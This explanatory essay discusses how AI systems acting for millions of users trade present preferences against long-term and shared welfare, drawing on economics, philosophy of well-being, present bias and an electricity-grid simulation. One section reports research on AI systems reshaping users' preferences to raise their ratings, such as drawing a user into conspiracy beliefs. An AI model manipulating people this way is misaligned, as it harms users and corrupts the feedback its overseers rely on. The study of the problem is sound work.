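# Short-term preferences, long-term welfare and global welfare when AI systems act for millions of people

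## What the conflict is about

AI systems that serve the public mostly act on what people want at the moment of use. A video service picks the next clip from what a viewer has already watched, a chatbot answers in ways people have rated highly, and a software agent books the flight its user asked for. This often serves people well. But what someone wants now can differ from what is good for that person next year, for other people today, or for people not yet born. A single system may now act for hundreds of millions of users. How it should act when users' immediate wants conflict with their own later welfare or the welfare of others is a question for economics, moral philosophy and machine learning.

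The problem arises even when a home assistant controls the heating of just one house. The owner likes 22 °C, so the assistant keeps the house at that temperature day and night, all winter. The house is warm whenever she checks, so the assistant does its job perfectly by the only measure it has.

When the bill arrives at the end of the month, the owner may find that she would rather have had a slightly cooler house and the money. This gap between what she wants now and what is good for her later can be called the bill gap. It exists only when another setting would have left her better off over the whole winter. Present bias, the extra weight that people give to the immediate moment, can cause it. If she foresaw the cost and still thinks the warmth was worth it, there is no gap.

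The house also shares a transformer with its neighbors. If the heating is electric and many houses draw power in the same cold hour, the load can exceed what the transformer can safely carry, and the voltage drops for the houses at the far end of the line. Eventually the network company installs bigger equipment and spreads the cost over everyone's bills, including those of people who keep their houses cool. This conflict is between the owner and other people in the present.

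Emissions create another conflict, between people now and people later. Some of the electricity comes from plants that burn gas or coal, and much of the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Many of the people who live with the resulting warming had no say in the temperature of the house and no way to complain about it.

### Basic terms

A person's preference is what she wants, or would pick from the options on offer. Satisfying it means giving her what she wants, whether or not it is good for her. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of, and some hold that it consists of satisfied preferences, but the two words still mean different things. For example, the owner who regrets her heating bill got what she wanted and may still be worse off.

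Global welfare is the welfare of everyone affected, combined by a stated rule. The simplest rule is to add it up. A large gain for one person can then outweigh small losses for many, while a rule that favors the worst off may forbid the same trade.

Suppose a system picks the option that best meets the user's present want. For any person or group, the gap is the welfare they would have had under the option that is best for them, minus the welfare they actually get. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the option the user wants now is also the best one for that person or group.

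An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. The warm house's emissions and the strain it puts on the grid are externalities, but the bill is not, because the owner pays it herself.

Externalities can produce a social dilemma, in which each person gains by making a certain choice, but all are worse off if everyone makes it. For example, a hundred households might share one transformer. Each can save 3 euros by heating in the cheapest hour, but each one that does so adds 5 cents to every household's costs, including its own. A household therefore gains 2.95 euros by heating in that hour, whatever the others do. If all hundred do it, each saves 3 euros but bears 5 euros in added costs, which leaves it 2 euros worse off than if none had.

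Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, session length or return visits. Companies record it because it costs little to collect and is available immediately, but it is only loosely related to either preference or welfare. An owner who opens her heating app ten times a day may love the app, or she may keep opening it because her home is cold.

### How the systems learn what people want

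A recommender system chooses which items to show a user from a stock too large to browse. The operator records what each user clicks, watches and buys, and trains a model to predict how likely the user is to click on, finish or buy each candidate item. The service ranks the candidates by these predictions, shows the top few, and adds the user's response to the training data. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior, without asking the user, a revealed preference. If a homeowner turned up the thermostat at seven every day for some weeks, a home assistant that worked this way would start turning it up shortly before seven. It would have no data on settings that she would have been content with but never tried.

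AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn a good deal from ratings of single answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, then train it further on written examples of good answers. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons, the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) points out that a person may prefer an answer because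 it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or just shorter, and that all of this goes into one number, which doesn't record the reason.

That number also reflects a judgment that someone made soon after reading the answer. Training on such judgments assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) spell out this assumption in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* and call a narrow reliance on it "alignment myopia." Their paper is a review and a proposal with no new measurements, so it doesn't establish how far the assumption fails, which is an empirical question. They also say that training is not the only source of the long-term risks they describe.

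An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment account. The user's instruction is used as a proxy for their preference, and developers reward the agent for getting the task done. Zhou and colleagues list the usual training signals for agents as success on long tasks, efficiency and the results of using tools. They note that these signals work very well when success is easy to check, such as when a program can be run against tests. "Keep the house at 22 °C" is such a task, since a thermometer shows whether the agent has succeeded. They foresee problems with whatever the instruction leaves out. An agent may pursue efficiency and ignore whether a step can be undone, whether anyone consented to it, or whom else it affects. These omissions matter more as the agent does more without supervision.

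Some agents now act without an instruction for each task. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot is always on, looks through the user's connected email and calendar for changes the user may have missed, and can sign in to websites if the user permits it. It can also pay for things, but the user confirms every payment. Such an agent has to work out what its user wants partly from material the user never addressed to it.

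Actual products mix these methods. The model inside an agent has usually been trained with RLHF, and a company that runs a chatbot can count return visits as a video service can.

### What scale adds

Mediasat reported that in December 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million who pay. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks. At either scale, though, even a small flaw can affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a thousand led to slightly worse advice than it should have, 1.2 million people would get worse advice every week.

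When one AI system answers everybody, or many systems follow the same rule, the mistakes tend to be in the same direction. A large profession also gives a lot of bad advice, but its members differ from one another, so some of their mistakes cancel out.

Household electricity is an unusually clear example of this conflict. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German network in which 99 homes and small businesses share one transformer. Of these, 30% had an electric car, 30% had a heat pump (an electric heater that moves warmth into the house from outside) and 30% had solar panels. Each car and each heat pump had its own program, which used the electricity price to calculate the cheapest schedule for that device alone. The programs did not exchange information. In the winter week, they all scheduled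 their devices for the same few quarter-hours after midnight, and the load on the transformer peaked at 253% of its rating.

When the researchers switched off the optimization for comparison, the peak was 78.5%, although the cars made the same trips and took the same energy from the grid. The cars charged at scattered times in the afternoon and evening, and the heat pumps ran whenever the houses needed heat. When Hein and colleagues varied the size and efficiency of the heat pumps, the peak under price optimization fell by only 1 to 3%, because the devices all still followed the same rule and the same price. The simulation covers a single network, the programs know prices a week ahead, and the researchers deliberately chose heat pumps that would bring out the effect, so the 253% figure is not a forecast for any real street.

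Scale also speeds up some feedback. A recommender can register a click within a second and an assistant can collect a rating within a minute, from so many people that the operator can compare two versions of a product in days and then change its behavior for all users at once. This helps when something has visibly gone wrong. But the heating bill takes a month to arrive, the transformer takes years to wear out, and the climate takes decades to change, so these outcomes enter the training data late or not at all. Zhou and colleagues consider user preference an incomplete target partly because satisfaction in the moment may not reflect later consequences, and partly because the user's preference may leave out third parties and future users.

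### Closing one gap can widen another

The size of any one of the bill gap, the grid gap and the emissions gap does not determine the size of the other two. Some invented numbers for three heating plans illustrate this. Higher is better throughout, the owner's welfare is her comfort minus her bill, and everyone's welfare is a plain sum.

| Heating plan | Comfort now | Bill | Neighbors | Later people | Owner's welfare | Everyone's welfare |
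|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C around the clock | 10 | −6 | −2 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Heat hard in the cheapest hours | 9 | −3 | −5 | −3 | 6 | −2 |
| 20 °C, at staggered hours | 7 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

An assistant that considers only comfort picks 22 °C around the clock, which leaves the owner 2 points below her best possible score. If its developers teach it to count the bill as well, it heats in the cheapest hours and closes that gap. But the harm to the neighbors rises from 2 to 5, future people are no better off, and the total falls. The staggered plan has the highest total, but it returns the owner to her original score of 4.

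The German simulation has the same structure. Programs that minimized each household's bill produced the highest peak load on the transformer. When Hein and colleagues had one program schedule every device together to keep the peak low, without considering what anyone paid, the load never rose above 37.9%, the same peak as on a network with no electric cars or heat pumps. They also tried adding a grid fee that varied by the hour while households still optimized separately, but this mostly moved the peak to different hours and barely lowered it.

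Cutting emissions can similarly conflict with limiting the load on the grid. A household that replaces a gas furnace with a heat pump no longer burns gas for heating, but its heating adds to the load on the grid. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *Managing the load profile*, which covers British homes, reports that heat pumps cut energy use but raise peak demand.

Sometimes two gaps widen together. S&P Global (2022) described research on smart thermostats that turn up the heat before people wake. When thousands in one city do this at about the same time, while renewable power is scarce, the grid has to draw on fossil-fuel plants, so heating each bedroom adds to both the strain on the grid and the emissions. One of the researchers told Utility Dive that this was not yet a problem, because few homes had heat pumps. Two gaps can also shrink together. UVA Darden's *Smart thermostats and consumer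 behavior* presents research in which small changes to the design and use of thermostats could lower household bills and ease the strain on the grid.

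## What people choose, what they want and what is good for them

The scores for the three heating plans were calculated as the owner's comfort minus her bill. This is a convenient measure of her welfare, but many philosophers would reject it. Developers who train AI systems on users' choices also rely on those choices as a guide to welfare. Whether the choices are a good guide depends on what "preference" means and on what makes a life go well.

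### Four senses of preference

Suppose the owner turns the thermostat up to 22 °C most evenings. Her revealed preference, the one her behavior indicates, is for 22 °C. If the assistant asks her, she may say 21 °C, which is her stated preference. Her informed preference is the one she would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts, such as what each extra degree costs. But she may know the cost and still turn up the heat when she comes in from the cold. Her reflective preference is what she says she wants for herself when she is informed and not swayed by a momentary urge, perhaps while reviewing last month's bill.

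A person's behavior, stated preferences, informed preferences and reflective preferences often agree. When they differ, none of them is a fully reliable measure of what she wants. Her behavior depends on which options were available. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that what people say about an experience varies with when they are asked. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, since the conditions that define it may never occur. A person can report a reflective preference, but someone has to decide when she is informed and calm enough for the report to count.

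### Three theories of welfare

The usual classification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows, divides theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. This view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The best-known case against it is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. A hedonist can reply that this intuition itself helps people get pleasure. People who value reading or games for their own sake become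 absorbed in them, and probably enjoy themselves more than people who pursue pleasure directly.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. What she wants has to actually happen, so the would-be novelist on the machine has not fulfilled her desire. Economists had a practical reason to like this view, since pleasure is hard to measure and choices can be observed. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, recounts how in 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou used money as an indirect measure of satisfaction, and how later economists came to treat satisfied preferences as welfare itself.

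The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a difficult case for the view that welfare is the sum of satisfied desires. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is free and always available. On this view, addiction makes the user's life better because it adds a strong desire each day that is satisfied at once, yet few people would want to start taking the drug.

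Desire theorists have tried to fix their theory in several ways. One is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, such as the desire not to be an addict. But a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may want to stay only because he has no idea what life as a gardener would be like. Counting only informed desires solves this problem but creates others. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Some philosophers therefore ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. But the informed self might despise the actual one, and if the theorist stipulates that it wants only what is good for the actual person, the account is circular. Information may also leave strange desires unchanged. John Rawls imagined a brilliant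 person who wants above all to count blades of grass, and philosophers still disagree about whether that would be the best life for such a person.

Heathwood thinks that much of this repair work may be unnecessary. Someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries, satisfies one desire by eating it but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to feel sick. The simple theory can count eating the pie as good in itself but bad for him overall. To handle the case of Parfit's drug, Heathwood suggests that a theorist might count only desires for things a person finds truly appealing, and ignore a mere disposition to pursue something. This distinction matters for any system that learns from behavior, because a click shows that a person was disposed to pursue something but may not show that they found it truly appealing.

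Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their hardest case is someone who cares for nothing on the list. Telling a contented recluse that friends would improve his life sounds odd if he would neither want nor enjoy them, and critics call the view elitist. A hybrid theory avoids this problem by counting friendship as a benefit only when the person also wants or enjoys it. Another response is to put autonomy on the list, so that pushing friends on the recluse also harms him by reducing his autonomy.

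The theories give similar answers about most ordinary lives, since nearly everyone wants friends and enjoys having them. They disagree about cases like that of a lonely man who enjoys talking to a chatbot and believes that it cares about him. A hedonist would count all of his enjoyment as good for him. A desire theorist would ask whether he wanted to be cared for or only to feel cared for, and an objective-list theorist would ask whether this is friendship at all.

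### The argument from choice to welfare

A designer who ranks items by clicks can defend the practice with a short argument:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. People prefer what is good for them.
3. So giving people what they choose makes them better off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers on recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding, though few designers put it so bluntly.

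People sometimes make mistakes and choose something other than what they prefer. Machine learning researchers usually allow for this with the Boltzmann rationality model, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to e^(β·E[*U*(*c*)]). Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the satisfaction the person can expect from *c*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. The reward-model formula for comparing two chatbot answers is the case with two options and β = 1.

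The model treats human errors as random, so they average out with enough data, but many human errors are systematic. People respond to how an option is framed, fear losses more than they value equal gains, misjudge small probabilities, and keep to habits when better options appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that, even with a bias toward simple explanations, behavior alone cannot rule out that a person is systematically acting *against* her preferences. Inferring her preferences therefore also requires an assumption about how people think that doesn't come from the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would explain many habits and give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

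Addiction shows that the argument uses "prefer" ambiguously. If "prefer" means "be disposed to go for," then an addict prefers the drug, so people don't always prefer what is good for them. If it means "find truly appealing," an addict may take a drug he doesn't prefer, so people don't always choose what they prefer. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting can occur without liking, and that this helps to explain addiction. The argument has to use "prefer" in the same sense throughout, and in cases like this no sense of the word makes both premises true.

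People also knowingly prefer things that are worse for them. A parent may give up a career for a sick child, and someone may tell the truth just because she cares about honesty, even though it harms her greatly and benefits nobody. These people have made no mistake, and an assistant that tried to correct them would be misinterpreting their choices.

People can also come to want less because their options are poor. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "sour grapes," after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people adapt their preferences to their conditions, including oppressive ones. A woman from a village where girls leave school at ten may truthfully say that she doesn't want to study. If she gets everything she wants, a desire theorist may struggle to explain what is wrong with her situation.

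Not all adaptation is a misfortune, though. Few people would call a man deprived if he gave up on professional football and came to love coaching. He and the woman are equally content, but they differ in how their preferences formed and what other options they had. A record of their choices doesn't include that information.

So the argument doesn't hold in general, but choice is decent evidence of welfare when people know the options, soon find out how each one turns out, and can choose differently next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a single score from people's preferences in bounded tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality.

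A recommended outing can disappoint a user if the system ignores part of what the trip takes. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a user who crosses town to a highly rated restaurant, sits in traffic, and wishes she had gone to the café nearby. They define net utility as the benefit of an outing minus the money and time it takes to get there. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if net utility is sufficiently likely not to be negative. Another allows it only if the user can expect to lose little compared with her best alternative. If no place passes, the system recommends nothing. These rules account for travel time and expense, which popularity ratings leave out. But the model measures benefit by how well a place matches the user's preferences, so the rules don't protect her when those preferences are a bad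 guide to what is good for her.

### Correcting choices for mistakes

Behavioral economists have tried to keep choice as the standard of welfare while admitting that people choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose, roughly, that one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, and never takes stale bread when either is available. Then cake and fruit each count as better for her than bread, but neither counts as better than the other.

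This criterion never overrules anyone's choices, but it often leaves options unranked, including in the cases where a designer most needs a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, such as leaving out choices that the woman made after misreading a label. Each refinement yields more rankings, but somebody has to decide which choices were mistakes.

Other economists go further and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a strange picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell. The woman choosing between cake and fruit may know everything about both and reason flawlessly, and still feel more like having whichever one she sees first. In that case there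 is no error to remove, and her inconsistency is not evidence that she has a settled preference underneath.

One reply, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, is that the correction needs no inner agent. It can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. Her corrected preferences are then the ones she would have if her preferences were coherent. That removes the strange psychology, but there is usually more than one way to make preferences coherent. The woman's preferences would be coherent whether she always preferred cake or always preferred fruit. If an assistant orders her lunch based on her "true" preference, its designer may in practice have made the choice.

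### When the system changes the preference

A system that deals with someone every day can change what she wants, but the discussion so far has treated preferences as something a person has before the system acts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out how this influence affects the mathematics of training.

Researchers usually model such training as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to state *s*′, and the system receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the system's action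 can change θ as well as *s*. The same event can therefore earn different rewards depending on which version of the person rates it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function that could arise.

A heating example with invented numbers shows the effect. The assistant has to pick one temperature for a house for both November and December. At the start of November, the owner prefers 20 °C. If the assistant picks 23 °C, she gets used to the warmth, and by December 20 °C feels cold to her. If it picks 20 °C, her taste stays the same.

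| Plan | Rated by her original self | Rated by her self once used to warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C in both months | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 23 °C in both months | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Her original self prefers the cooler plan and her later self prefers the warmer one, so the designer has to decide whose ratings count.

If the assistant uses her initial preferences throughout, it picks 20 °C, by 12 to 8. If each month counts as she rates it at the time, the cooler plan scores 6 + 6 = 12 and the warmer one 4 + 9 = 13, so the assistant overheats the house in November against her wishes because this raises her rating in December. If it judges each plan by the preferences she ends up with, it picks 23 °C by a wider margin, 18 to 12. Comparing 18 with 12 assumes that her two selves score on the same scale, which the example does not guarantee.

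If people rate each month at the time, an AI system has a reason to change them so that they give higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who can be exposed to conspiracy theories by an AI system. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer and he rates each later one at +100, so the total is positive by the third exposure. The researchers also study a simple class of problems in which a person has one of two possible reward functions and a change from one to the other can't be reversed. They prove that if changing the person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do it.

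Making the system plan only one step ahead would protect Bob and the owner, but would still leave people exposed to clickbait, which earns a high reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later.

Sticking to initial preferences also causes problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep supplying them and will draw him back if he loses interest. Serving people's initial preferences can even lead them to abandon those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will then rate every period at −10.

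If a system is judged by a person's final preferences, any change it causes counts as a success as long as the person ends up pleased with it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this standard, since an answer may already have influenced people by the time they rate it.

If a system may cause only those changes that the person would endorse, we have to decide when she must endorse them. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that it can make her happier by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. The later Alice endorses the change, but the earlier one would have been horrified. If only the later Alice's endorsement counts, the assistant can secure approval for a change by making the change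 itself. But a rule that asked only the earlier self would also block some good changes, such as learning to love music that sounds like noise at first.

A designer might instead look for a neutral reference point, such as the preferences a person would have developed without the system. But people's preferences can develop badly on their own, and using this reference point gives up on helping her do better. The designer might also give priority to one set of preferences, such as those she would have if she were well informed, but that choice already requires a view about what is good for her.

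Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every possible version of the person must rate the system's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. If the owner would have kept the house at 20 °C without the assistant, the warmer plan fails because her original self rates it 8 and doing nothing 12. The test allows influence that all her possible selves welcome, but in Bob's case and many others, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

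Carroll and colleagues use toy examples, which prove that each standard can fail but not how often it would. They also raise a problem that better data could not fix. Someone could keep all the numbers in Bob's case but replace the conspiracy theories with, for example, a music course, so that the change in him looks like an improvement. Our judgment of the influence would change even though the mathematics stayed the same. So the right standard may not follow from the ratings, even with perfect knowledge of what every version of the person would say. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

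### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should not have preferences as its target. A preference, in the mathematical sense, only ranks two options. It leaves out the reasons, which people draw from values such as health or honesty, and without them a system is unlikely to predict what someone would endorse in a new situation. Sometimes the reasons don't settle which option is better. A person who must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. There are also preferences that nobody should serve, such as an angry man's wish to hurt someone.

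Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a user wants. It helps her understand a hard choice without making it for her, and it respects other people as well as her. Her values can take priority over what she asks for in the moment. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would want it for themselves. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information about how to help her. The paper is a broad review, and they say it isn't meant to prove any one of its theses decisively.

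The best defense of preferences is that every alternative requires someone to decide what is good for other people. The economist John Harsanyi called his version of this idea "preference autonomy", the principle that only a person's own wants can be the ultimate test of what is good or bad for him. A company that judges its system by what a good assistant would do, rather than by what the user chose, gains discretion over millions of people's lives, and it has commercial interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards. But a negotiated standard still binds the people who disagreed with it, while a system that follows preferences can treat each user differently.

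This defense doesn't depend on the claim that people prefer what is good for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that the owner's overheated house is bad for her and still believe that nobody else should turn down the heat. Robert Sugden, a critic of corrected preferences, takes a related position on economics as a whole. According to Collins's review, *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian foundation of economics with a contractarian one, based on what people could agree to rather than on total welfare.

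Preferences can be worth following even when they are a poor measure of welfare, because following them guards against imposing values on people. This protection is weaker when the system has helped to form the preference. If the assistant spent November getting the owner used to 23 °C, then deferring to her in December means deferring partly to a decision the assistant made for her.

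## Preferring the present within one life

People's preferences also change without an assistant's influence. An owner who plans on Sunday to keep the house at 20 °C all week may turn up the thermostat on Monday evening, though she has learned nothing new. The only difference is that the extra warmth is now immediate instead of a day away. Economists explain such reversals by how the weight people give a benefit depends on how soon they will get it.

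### Discounting at a constant rate

The standard model comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1937 assumed that people discount future satisfaction at a constant rate. If each day's delay multiplies the weight of a benefit by δ, a number between 0 and 1, then a benefit of size *u* that arrives in *t* days is worth δ^*t* × *u* today. This is exponential discounting. Samuelson was looking for a way to measure satisfaction, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He did not intend the model as advice, or mainly as a theory of choice over time. He chose a constant rate for simplicity and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a discounted sum of this kind.

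A person who discounts at a constant rate can be very impatient, but she never reverses a plan just because time has passed. Suppose δ is 0.8 and she can have 10 units of comfort on Monday or 12 on Tuesday. On Monday she compares 10 with 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and takes the 10. On Sunday she would have made the same choice, because the extra day of waiting multiplies both values by 0.8, to 8 and 7.68, so the larger one stays larger.

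Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that a person who keeps reconsidering her plan is sure to stick to it only if she discounts at a constant rate. His proof allows the weight of a benefit to depend in any way on its distance from the present. If the rate varies with that distance, the relative weight of two dates shifts as they come closer, so a division of spending between 1957 and 1958 that looked best in 1956 may no longer look best in 1957. Preferring a particular calendar date doesn't cause this inconsistency. Champagne may be worth more to someone on his birthday, but it doesn't gain further value as the birthday approaches.

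Strotz supposed that most people are born giving too much weight to the near future. He pointed to resolutions with the words "starting next week," and to the US Army's custom of offering volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted.

### One extra factor for everything after now

*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) describes this tendency with a simple formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. A benefit now has weight 1, and benefits one, two and three periods away have weights βδ, βδ² and βδ³. The factor δ represents ordinary time preference. The factor β, when below 1, represents present bias and reduces the weight of every future benefit by the same proportion. Economists call the formula quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply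 at first and then flattens, which psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people.

The formula produces reversals because β affects a choice only when one of the options is available immediately. Suppose the owner has a home battery that fills with solar power every afternoon. Using the charge to warm the house that evening gives her 10 units of comfort, while saving it for the next morning, when the house is coldest, gives her 12. Let β be 0.7, with no other discounting (δ = 1).

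| When she decides | Use the charge in the evening | Save it for the next morning | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| That evening | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Use it |
| The evening before | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Save it |

An assistant that learns from what she does in the evening will use the charge every evening, and she gets 3,650 units of comfort over a year. An assistant that asks her the evening before and acts on her answer will save the charge every time, and she gets 4,380 units, which is 730 more. More data would not help the first assistant, because she makes the same choice every evening, which looks like a stable preference for warm evenings.

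### Foreseeing one's own bias

People with the same bias can behave very differently depending on whether they expect it to continue. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare "sophisticated" people, who know they will still be biased in the future, with "naive" people, who believe they will act as they now wish from tomorrow on.

Foresight helps when a task is unpleasant now but beneficial later. Suppose sealing the drafty windows takes the owner 10 units of effort, and each day of delay adds 1 unit to her later bills. With β at 0.7, doing it today counts as 10 and doing it tomorrow seems to count as only 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, so she waits. If she is naive, she makes the same calculation every day, and after a month she has lost 30 units to avoid a job that takes 10. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will be tempted to wait again tomorrow. A five-day delay would count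 as 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, which is worse than doing the job now, so she never waits more than four days.

Foresight can make things worse when the activity is pleasant. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 10 this week, 13 next week and 17 the week after. A naive owner waits this week, because 0.7 × 17 = 11.9 is more than 10. Next week she gives in and drinks it, because 13 is more than 11.9. A sophisticated owner foresees that she will give in next week, so waiting is worth at most 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 to her. She drinks the wine now and gets only 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very small bias can greatly reduce the welfare of naive people when the task is unpleasant, and of sophisticated people when it is pleasant. They think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. An assistant that only warns its users about their bias may therefore help them with unpleasant tasks but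 leave them worse off with pleasant ones.

### Commitment devices

A sophisticated person, who can predict her own behavior, can also use a commitment device, which removes an option from her later self or makes it less attractive. For example, the owner might tell her assistant to save the battery charge and to refuse if she asks for it in the evening. Strotz lists older examples, such as Christmas clubs, which lock away savings until December at poor rates of interest. He also chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest on the earlier payments.

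Laibson argues that anything valuable but hard to sell quickly can serve the same purpose. A house or a pension produces benefits for years, but the owner cannot easily turn it into cash to spend right away. At the end of 1994, over two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets was of this kind. In Laibson's model, new financial products that give people quick access to their money can therefore leave them worse off. An assistant that can sell, borrow and order at any hour might have a similar effect by removing delays that some people relied on.

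Economists regard demand for such devices as strong evidence of present bias. A person who discounts at a constant rate has no reason to pay for fewer options, and neither does a naive person, who expects to behave well anyway. The evidence is weaker when a device has other benefits. Laibson notes that people also hold hard-to-sell assets for their returns, and that many retirement plans offer tax advantages.

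Low demand for commitment is less informative, because people may have no present bias, or may have one and not foresee it. Strotz gives a third explanation, which is that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, and will pay to keep their options open. For example, an owner who locks the battery can't use it if her child has a fever that evening.

People also resist temptation without any device. The psychologist George Ainslie argues in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control* that the quasi-hyperbolic formula doesn't easily explain how someone can pay full attention to a temptation and still turn it down. He prefers the original hyperbola, which he says predicts this kind of self-control in detail, but admits that it makes a person's choices harder to predict from her past incentives.

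### How strong the bias is

The value of 0.7 in the battery example is invented, but economists have estimated β many times. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. For money, they estimated β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting of results. For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (interval 0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. The bias was stronger for work than for money, and stronger still for things that people consume.

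Present bias changes a choice only when the gain from waiting is small enough. With δ at 1, a person takes the immediate benefit if the later one is larger by a fraction less than 1/β − 1. That threshold is about 7% at β = 0.938, the average for money, and about 33% at β = 0.75, the average for other rewards. Saving the battery charge brings 20% more comfort, so the owner would save it at the first value and use it at the second. She would also save it at 0.857, the top of the second interval. Even modest uncertainty about β can therefore make it unclear whether an assistant that follows her evening choices harms her.

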